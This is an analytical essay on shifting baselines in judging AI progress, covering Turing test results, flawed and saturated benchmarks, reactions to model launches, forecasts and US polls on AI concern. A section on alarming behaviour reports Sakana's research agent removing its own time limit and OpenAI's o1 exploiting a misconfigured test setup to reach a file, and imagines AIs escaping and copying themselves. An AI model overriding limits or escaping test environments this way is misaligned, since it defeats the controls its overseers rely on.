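If judges could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human about 50 percent of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real human significantly more often than that.

Turing's own forecast was more modest. He expected that in about 50 years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so the machine would win at least 30 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that level even without a persona. Turing offered the figure as a prediction, but anyone who had treated it as a pass mark would have said the models passed on these weaker results.

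Several arguments count against treating the result as evidence of intelligence. The oldest is that behavior is the wrong thing to measure. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following a rule book. He would seem fluent to people outside without understanding a word. Searle published this 45 years before any program passed Jones and Bergen's test, so he could not have changed the standard to exclude GPT-4.5. His argument also implies that no conversation, however good, could settle whether a machine is intelligent.

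Another objection is that the researchers helped the model. Jones told Popular Science that his team tried many prompts and had to stop the model from sounding like ChatGPT, for instance by having it write in sentence fragments. Without such help, GPT-4.5's win rate halved. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concedes that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This limits what the experiment showed, though it concerns the model's judgment about how to pass more than its ability to hold the conversation.

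The judges' methods also cast doubt on whether the test measures intelligence. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a machine could fail by knowing too much. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Bergen reached this view after machines had passed, but based it on evidence about how judges decided, and it would be a good objection even if the machines had failed.

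Alexander predicted in 2024 that language models would pass the Turing test "without fanfare" and that nobody would care. He was wrong about the fanfare, since Popular Science remarked on the amount of publicity. Not everyone raised the standard, either. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) replied that one must first settle a metaphysical question and an epistemological one. Someone who holds that view can reject every test result without changing position.

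### Cheap tricks, moved goalposts or unintelligent parts

Alexander's essay lists many more retired tests. In the 2010s, several AI scientists held that no machine could solve Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, without true understanding. When a GPT model solved them, some of those scientists suspected that it had seen the questions in training. AI then succeeded at poetry, mathematical proofs and protein folding, and each time people gave a reason why the success did not count.

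Alexander considers three explanations. Imitating intelligence with simple tricks may be easier than anyone expected, as ELIZA suggested. People's egos may be too fragile for them ever to credit a machine with intelligence. Or intelligence may always consist of processes, such as search and pattern matching, that look unintelligent to anyone who understands them. He accepts all three to some extent. A single advance usually looks to him like a simple trick, but when he considers many advances together, people seem to keep raising the standard. On reflection, he finds the third explanation most convincing.

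Alexander's reactions therefore depend on his baseline. Someone who judges each new ability separately can dismiss it as a trick, and may never ask how many such tricks would together amount to intelligence.

The explanation that machines succeed by using tricks has become weaker since he wrote. In 2024 he could fairly say that AI had produced original proofs only for specific types of problem, and that hardly anyone was interested in them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model underlying both has since solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check it. A trick usually works only on the task it was made for, as Deep Blue's search did. The idea that intelligence has unintelligent parts is consistent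 with the new achievements, but it would also have been consistent with their absence, so they are not much evidence for it.

### When alarming behavior becomes a bug

Alexander then applies the pattern to dangerous AI. Around 2010, he writes, people could easily say what such an AI would do: lie to its users, act against its creators' wishes, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done versions of all of these, and each case had a dull explanation.

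One example was a program from the Japanese startup Sakana that ran computer science experiments and wrote papers about them. When it could not finish within its time limit, it edited its code to remove the limit. The writer Jimmy Koppel pointed out that the program's coding tool worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix. The error was a timeout, so the obvious fix was to allow more time.

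The other main example was OpenAI's o1, also known as Strawberry. OpenAI tested its hacking ability by asking it to break into a protected file, but had set up the test so badly that the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the system and used it to start a new test environment containing the file. OpenAI called the behavior benign but conceded that it showed elements of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will all find it useful to acquire resources and power.

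Alexander imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to escape and copy themselves across the internet, and people treat this as one more problem for cybersecurity staff. He suspects that nothing will seem frightening once a real AI has done it.

Intelligence depends partly on how a machine reaches its answer, so if Deep Blue won by brute force, that is a reason to doubt that it was intelligent. Harm depends much less on the method. A program that removes a time limit because it treats the limit as an error could remove a safety limit for the same reason. Koppel's account is reassuring in one respect, since a program that only fixes errors is less worrying than one that seeks power. But it also implies that the behavior will recur whenever the program treats a limit as an error, unless the developers block it.

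The essay's examples are also a weak test of its prediction, because they did little or no damage. People who were not alarmed by them may have judged them correctly. The Hugging Face hack, which Senator Sanders cited in calling for a ban, frightened at least some people even though a real AI had done it.

### When an old test deserves to go

Nadin (2023), in *Intelligence at any price?*, offers one way to stop the definition of machine intelligence from drifting. He doubts that anyone can tell whether general AI is a moving target while the definition of AI is so ambiguous. He argues that a machine's performance should be weighed against the means it needs, and proposes energy use and the amount of data as measures for comparing machines with living things. On this view, it was reasonable to discount Deep Blue's brute force even though it won. The criterion is less useful for safety, because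 a system that used a power station's output to design a weapon would score badly but still be dangerous.

Tests can also fail because their problems are faulty. SWE-bench Verified was a leading test of programming ability, with 500 real problems from open-source software. A model had to write a fix without seeing the automated checks that would grade it. OpenAI, which had created this version in 2024, abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of those audited had serious faults. Some checks, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned.

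Those 138 problems were among the hardest, so the share of faulty ones in the whole test was probably lower. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, or 16 percent of the test. If a model could not solve any of them without inside knowledge, its highest possible score would be about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. An observer could have mistaken that small gain for a slowdown in AI, when the test had little room left for improvement.

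When OpenAI probed models from three companies, including its own, all of them could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks, which showed that they had seen some of the material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty checks made the models' scores too low and leaked answers made them too high, and nobody can tell from the score alone which error was larger.

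OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70 percent, so models must have passed some broken ones. They could do so because some checks accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI competes on these tests and has an interest in which ones stay in use, but the faults it described are specific enough for others to check.

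### How new tests make progress harder to see

Researchers retire many tests simply because models get nearly everything right. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* after models had passed 90 percent on MMLU, a popular older test. Experts around the world contributed its 3,000 questions in dozens of subjects, and the paper's abstract described it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind".

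In early 2025 the best model scored 8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so some of the gain may come from the tools rather than the model. The version of the paper that Nature published in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, had already dropped "last exam" from the title and called the test "expert-level" where the earlier abstract had said "final".

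In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its overall index because leading models had mastered it. In October, it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent. The company runs the new test without tools, so its results are not comparable with the 74.2 percent. Anyone who starts following AI with HLE-Diamond will see leading models score around two-thirds, but won't see the earlier climb from 8 percent.

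Replacing tests can make an overall index fall while models improve. Suppose an index averages two tests, and a model scores 90 percent on one and 50 percent on the other, so the index is 70. Replacing the easier test with a new one on which the model scores 20 percent lowers the index to 35, though the model has not changed.

Something like this happened to the Artificial Analysis index. The blogger datamager noticed that its top score fell from 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, to 61 by the time of GPT-5.6. After the October revision changed the tests, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the leader's score in November as 65, four points below the August 2025 record. The revision also widened the gap between the best models and the best open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to run, from 3 points to 12. A reader who missed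 the change of tests might have thought that the open models had suddenly fallen behind.

School examiners solved this problem long ago. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, changes its questions every year, but scores stay comparable because some questions with a known difficulty appear in more than one exam. The Epoch Capabilities Index links AI benchmarks in a similar way. Suppose that a model with a known capability *C* takes a new test and scores 15 percent. With the standard S-shaped curve, solving the index's formula for the test's difficulty gives

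*D* = *C* + 1.73/*α*

The low score raises the estimate of *D* but does not change the estimate of *C*, whereas an ordinary average would count the same 15 percent against the model. Estimating the steepness *α* as well requires scores from several models.

datamager built a scale that holds the scores of older models fixed and calibrates new tests against them. On it, GPT-5 has 1,571 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,900. The data came from Artificial Analysis, whose own index had fallen by eight points over the same period. When datamager measured the older models again on a new set of tests, their scores stayed within 1 percent.

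Epoch AI notes that linked scales inherit the faults of the benchmarks they combine, and that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests without improving it generally. Linked scales also need a steady supply of hard tests, and datamager found only two in the Artificial Analysis set whose difficulty still exceeded the best models' ability. But these scales can reveal changes in the pace of progress that separate tests would miss. In simulations, Epoch AI's method could reliably detect a doubling of that pace within two to three months.

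Along with the October revision, Artificial Analysis introduced a Progress Index that tracks models on "one continuous scale". The regular index is still useful to a customer choosing between this month's models, who has little reason to care how they compare with GPT-5, but a legislator who wants to know how far AI has come needs the Progress Index.

### What a law should name

A ban on "superintelligence" depends on what counts as intelligence, which people tend to revise when machines succeed. The Sanders bill covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Suppose a court works from a list of 100 cognitive tasks and a system beats people at 60 of them, so the ban applies. If the developer then persuades the court that 40 of those 60 are mere computation and do not belong on the list, the system beats people at only 20 of the remaining 60 tasks. The ban no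 longer applies, even though the system's abilities have not changed.

A law can avoid the argument over what counts as intelligence by naming a specific task. For example, a ban on any system that can break into a specified test network without human help would apply whether the system used deep insight or brute force, so nobody would have to agree on whether hacking takes intelligence.

A law that defines dangerous AI by a task may pick the wrong task. A 1975 law banning machines that could beat the world chess champion would have outlawed Deep Blue, which was harmless, but not a language model that played chess badly and could help someone write a computer virus. Setting a precise threshold does not fix a bad test. If a law took effect at 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a model probably could not reach that score without having seen some of the answers.

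Legislators could instead set a legal limit on a scale that links scores from different tests, and let officials replace the tests. The limit would then stay the same when a test became too easy, though its position would depend on the statisticians who linked the tests. Companies now want high scores, and critics worry about leaked answers and tuning to the tests. But a company close to the limit would want a low score, so officials would have to check that its model was performing as well as it could.

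## Has each new frontier model caused less surprise than the last?

New frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have not caused steadily less of a stir since 2023, although we would expect that if people's sense of normal rose along with AI. GPT-4 astonished people in March 2023, GPT-5 disappointed many in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in April 2026 before the public could use it.

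| Launch | Gain over a recent model | Gain over an older model | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Tasks 8 times as long as GPT-3.5's | Tasks 33 times as long as GPT-3's | Astonishment, calls for a pause |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Tasks 1.7 times as long as o3's | Tasks 27 times as long as GPT-4's | Headlines about AI hitting a wall |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026, the public version of Mythos | 1 index point above GPT-5.5 Pro | 88 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems, against under 10 percent for Opus 4.5 | Alarm about hacking |
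| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 index points above GPT-6 Astra | 13 index points above Fable 5 | A leading developer unsure whether it was a breakthrough |

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and most of the task lengths come from METR. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is rougher because it uses Ho and colleagues' conversion formula. The gain over an older model was large every time, so it cannot explain why the reactions differed.

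### GPT-4 had little to compete with

The awe began in late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. The media called its rise "shocking" and "mind-blowing", according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Experts may have been less surprised. Six years earlier, AI researchers had forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and the article judged their forecasts about right overall. But Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 did surprise most experts. Both can be true, because progress was uneven (AI could by then write high school essays but not fold laundry) and an average over 32 milestones can hide a big surprise in one area.

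GPT-4 persuaded people that the technology was useful as well as startling. The journalist Garrison Lovely recalls in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that Duolingo, Stripe, Morgan Stanley and others soon built it into their products. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning that AI could threaten human existence, and Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier research.

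GPT-4 also seemed more impressive because the public's baseline was old. GPT-3 dated from May 2020, and ChatGPT refined technology that was already almost a year old. OpenAI had no real competitor to show the public the steps in between, so many people saw nearly three years of progress within about four months.

### Why people called GPT-5 a disappointment

Many of the complaints about GPT-5 were not about its ability. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI shut down its older models without warning, and that some customers had treated them as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, from a user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression. Users also found the new model colder, according to *Sam Altman admits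 OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

A technical fault made things worse. ChatGPT now used a router to decide which version of GPT-5 should answer each question, and the router failed for part of launch day. As a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman explained in a statement reproduced by the developer Simon Willison (2025). The complaints can be explained without a shifted baseline, since people object when a company takes away a product they like, however good the replacement. Meanwhile, Altman said that traffic from software developers doubled in 48 hours, according to Futurism.

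Press coverage of GPT-5 focused more on whether progress had slowed. New Scientist described "modest gains", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Specialists mostly compared the model with its current rivals. In *GPT-5*, the analyst Peter Wildeford found it about level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on PhD-level science questions, and no better than Grok 4 on a test of abstract reasoning.

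Lovely objects that such comparisons use models only a few months older than GPT-5, whereas people remember GPT-4 as a leap because they compared it with much older technology. GPT-5 was also a leap compared with GPT-4. It could take in 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, up from 33,000, at less than a tenth of the price per token. It solved 65 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 had solved 2.8 percent. Epoch AI found dramatic gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on tests that were prominent in each period.

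Lovely concedes that METR's figures suggest a relative slowdown, because task length grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the second gain took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first. Task length therefore doubled slightly faster after GPT-4, every 6.1 months rather than every 6.7.

Lovely's claim that people weren't comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 is too sweeping. Alex Wilkins made that comparison in the New Scientist article, and named two tests on which the gain was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86, and GPT-5 added only a few points. HumanEval, a coding test, showed a similar pattern. But GPT-4's MMLU score left at most 14 points to gain, so no successor could have repeated its 42-point rise. GPT-4 was a reasonable baseline, but it had left little room for improvement on the tests Wilkins chose.

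GPT-5 was a small step mainly because it came less than four months after o3. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it gained 0.14 over o3, a rate of about 0.45 a year, almost the same as the average of 0.44 since GPT-4. Comparing GPT-5 with its rivals helps customers choose a model, but a comparison used to judge the pace of progress has to account for the time between releases.

### How the releases in between shrink a launch

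Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI alone released 4o, 4o-mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and 4.1, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). In the lag model, each of these could update a person's baseline and so reduce the gain they saw from GPT-5. Someone who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a gain of 0.14, or 13 percent of the total gain since GPT-4. Someone who compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of a year earlier, saw a gain of 0.84, six times as much. In task length, the first person saw a 1.7-fold improvement and the second a 22-fold one.

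Anyone comparing GPT-5 with models from even a year earlier should therefore have found it very impressive. Many reviewers did not, which is weak evidence that they measure progress from the last release instead of from an earlier date. The evidence is weak because they may also have been reacting to what OpenAI had promised.

Competition among companies adds to the effect. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by only about two points in seven weeks.

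However, people can't get used to a model they never noticed. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after OpenAI announced it in December 2024. Yet François Chollet, a co-creator of the ARC-AGI reasoning test whom some consider a skeptic, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough". A casual user who missed o3 still had something like GPT-4o as a baseline in August 2025 and should have found GPT-5 a big improvement. Wildeford's full title calls GPT-5 "a giant leap for normal people". The lag therefore explains reviewers' disappointment better than the general public's.

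The disappointment soon entered political debate. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely notes that Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, but this timing does not show that GPT-5 influenced the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against treating AI as a technology unlike any other, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they said that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged toward this view might have misunderstood it.

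### Models and warnings that did cause alarm

The Chinese startup DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI quietly announced o3. R1 set off a trillion-dollar selloff in technology stocks, according to Obsolete. It was not the most capable model at the time, but investors had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to the American ones. They were reacting more to who had built the model and what that meant for profits than to a new level of ability.

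After GPT-5, Lovely predicted that nobody was likely to repeat the "GPT-4 moment" until AI could automate AI research. Mythos Preview is at least a partial counterexample. Anthropic announced it eight months later and said it was too dangerous to release because it could find security holes in software and work out how to exploit them. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a "defanged" version that refused security work. Even so, the US government placed it under export controls three days after its release in June, and users regained access on July 1.

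OpenAI had also announced o3 months before the public could use it, so the two cases are easier to compare. Many news sites ignored o3, which was strong in mathematics, programming and science, while Mythos could break into computers. People may react more strongly to a specific danger than to a general gain in ability, although Anthropic's own warning must also have made Mythos more newsworthy. Fable 5's one-point lead on the index reflects little of the difference.

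In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit after four months and warned that AI could end humanity. The warning drew 142 million views on X, according to *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), which calls AI "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If that is right, people's boredom with a new chatbot is weak evidence of how they will respond to news about where AI is heading.

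These figures do not form a consistent series because Reddit votes, views on X, share prices and developer traffic measure different things. A post can also get millions of views from people who disagree with it. A proper test would count the same thing around every launch, such as searches for the model's name or news articles during the first two weeks. It would also need to adjust for the growing number of AI users and competing models.

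Surprise is easier to measure for the mathematical results of 2026, because experts had put dates on them beforehand. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On September 8, 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had expected faster progress than most, but gave such a result only a 7 percent chance by December 2027. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted one in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the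 forecast "pure fantasy".

By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. Newspapers would probably give the hundredth proof less space than the first even if readers were still amazed, because it is no longer news that AI can do such things. Even a consistent count of coverage is therefore an unreliable measure of surprise.

### Other reasons for a muted reception

When a new model fails to impress people, the improvement may be in work that most of them never do. Lovely noted that in June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions, and that by September 2024 o1 had surpassed human experts. Few people have such questions to ask. Many also use quick models that do not reason at length, and Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 at the frontier. Someone who always used the quick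 model would see less than half the progress, even if they remembered earlier models perfectly.

If people are simply getting used to AI, the heaviest users should be the hardest to impress. But heavy users who do difficult work should be the most impressed if that is mainly where the gains show. Willison, who builds software with these models, counts three turning points in the year to November 2026, which supports the second prediction.

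But Willison's standards have also risen. He writes that the class of models that began with Fable 5 in June is now "the baseline for what I expect from a frontier model". He used Fable 5.2 to get through problems he had put off for several years, yet he can't decide whether the model is a turning point or "just another incremental improvement". He is only one developer, but his account suggests that a person's baseline can rise within five months and new models can still exceed it. Launch-day reactions can also mislead, since he calls Opus 4.5 consequential "with hindsight", after he and many others spent December 2025 experimenting with the new tools.

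Overselling could also make a good model disappointing. Altman had said that GPT-5 scared him, and likened it to a PhD-level adviser on any topic. Lovely suggests that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which would probably have seemed to deserve it more. Researchers could test the effect of overselling by giving two groups the same model, described modestly to one group and grandly to the other. If the first group liked it much better, overselling would explain at least part of the disappointment.

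The models may already be good enough for many people. VandeHei and Allen describe a typical manager who uses AI mostly as a search engine and to improve emails and presentations. A blind test could distinguish this explanation from habituation. People would compare answers from this year's model and last year's on their own everyday tasks. If they can't tell which is better, the old model was good enough. If they clearly prefer the new one after being unimpressed by its launch, they had probably forgotten what the old one was like. Researchers could also have half the participants use GPT-4 for ten minutes before trying a current model, to see whether the reminder makes the current model more impressive.

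People may also be tired of launches. If so, fewer people should try each new model, and interest should recover after a few quiet months, whatever the size of the next improvement. Developers, at least, still switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that AI models have a "half-life" of six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* suggests that developers are less enthusiastic about new models, but they can switch every few weeks without being excited.

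### Specialists expected too little

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of written AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
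|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
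| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | The *AI 2027* scenario: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumed very rapid progress, underestimated revenue, though events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described. But Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment so far.

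Todd says he made these mistakes partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the Epoch index, where the old trend was 8 points a year and the new one 15, the halfway pace is 11.5. After 18 months, such a forecast would be about five points too low, or only four months of progress at the new pace. Yet Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent until 2030, and they came close more than three years early.

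His other reason explains more of that gap. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another will greatly underestimate later scores, even if they judged every existing model correctly. Habituation is not needed to explain this extrapolation error.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI reported that in a survey about progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the score was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming a few months later.

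People whose forecasts are too low ought to be surprised when the next model arrives. If they aren't, they may have forgotten what they expected or never have formed a clear expectation. Todd could see how wrong he had been because he had written down his forecasts as numbers.

### The public agrees about the present but not the future

Anthropic's August 2026 surveys help distinguish recognizing what AI can do now from predicting what it will be able to do later. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 Anthropic staff. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91 percent of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public.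 On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while employed US adults said 28 percent of theirs.

The public had apparently noticed much of what AI can do, and disagreed with the staff mostly about how far it would advance. Nobody can yet check whether the staff's forecasts for 2030 are right, and people who work at an AI company may be too optimistic about its product. Todd's review gives the staff's view some support, because the forecasters who expected the fastest progress have recently been more accurate.

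The agreement about the present is also less complete than it looks. The results exclude "don't know" answers, which made up 12 to 21 percent of the public's responses depending on the question, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. Including them would lower the 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. People who have paid little attention to AI are probably the most likely to say they don't know, so leaving them out would make the public seem better informed.

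The two groups also differ in what they get out of AI today. Sacher and colleagues found that 26 percent of adults who use AI at work said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of staff. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were logging six times as many working hours as its employees. Someone who agrees that AI writes good code but has never watched it do a week's work may expect less from the next model.

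Public expectations can still change quickly. When the polling company Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, 44 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39 percent. This was the largest change on any question. Within about a month, the public had moved closer to the staff's view. OpenAI had published the fluid-flow proof earlier in September, and Coxon's warning had spread across X that month, but the surveys cannot show whether either event changed anyone's mind.

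## Has public concern about AI faded as AI has improved?

Concern about AI in the United States rose sharply in 2023 and has stayed at about the same level since, while the technology has kept improving. The clearest record comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

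| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The total rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023. Over the same year, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46 to 36 percent, and the share who were mainly excited fell from 15 to 10. The total has since moved by two points at most, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

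Concern has not slid back toward 38 percent since 2023, as it should have if people had simply got used to AI. Three years may be too short a test, though, because in the study of weather posts on Twitter, people's sense of normal came from the weather two to eight years earlier.

Public concern about AI went from 52 to 50 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the tasks that the best model could complete became about 48 times as long. If concern followed capability, it should have risen every year.

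The lag model fits the trend in concern better, but its timing is wrong. In that model, the gap people perceive depends on the speed of progress, so concern could jump once when progress speeds up and then stay level. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024, when concern had already jumped, and concern did not rise in the following year. A simpler explanation is that many Americans first paid attention to AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, formed an opinion, and kept it.

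The question can also miss changes in how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Pew's total barely changed over the same period.

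### Concern rose among the young and eased in late middle age

The overall level of concern held steady, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is only part of the sample, so a change of three or four points may mean little, but changes this large are hard to attribute to chance.

These changes also cannot come mainly from people moving between age groups. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were too young for the survey in 2023. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 42 percent, about 94 percent of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55 percent. About a fifth of those aged 50 to 64 had entered that group since 2023. If the rest had not changed, almost none of these newcomers could have been more concerned than excited. Many people must therefore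 have changed their minds.

If baselines shift between generations, young people should accept AI most readily because they have the least experience of life without it. Until 2025, adults under 30 were always the least concerned age group, which fits this prediction. But in 2026 they were more concerned than every group except people over 65.

Younger adults use AI more than older adults and rate its abilities more highly, yet they are more likely to expect it to harm society, so unfamiliarity does not explain their concern. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 57 percent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults. They also found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and over. In a YouGov poll (2026), 48 percent of adults under 45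 said AI was at least as good as humans at reasoning, compared with 31 percent of those 45 and over.

Worry about jobs probably explains part of the change. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Many people that age are starting careers they will need for decades.

The fall among people aged 50 to 64 is the best evidence in Pew's data that concern fades with time. The share of this group who expect fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69 to 72 percent, so optimism about work does not explain the fall. Some may have become used to AI, while others may have found it useful or expect to retire before it affects them. But in another long-running survey, by Gallup, negative views of AI rose in every age group between 2025 and 2026, so the decline may depend on what pollsters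 ask.

People who use AI seem to view it more favorably. In June 2025, 51 percent of weekly users told YouGov (2025) that AI would have a positive effect on society, compared with 26 percent of all adults. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it, so this does not show that use makes people less worried. Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use rose from 33 percent of adults in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. If use greatly reduced concern, a rise of that size should have lowered the national level of concern.

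### Two years of improvement, then a reversal

In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Before the 2026 result, the decline could reasonably have suggested that people were getting used to AI.

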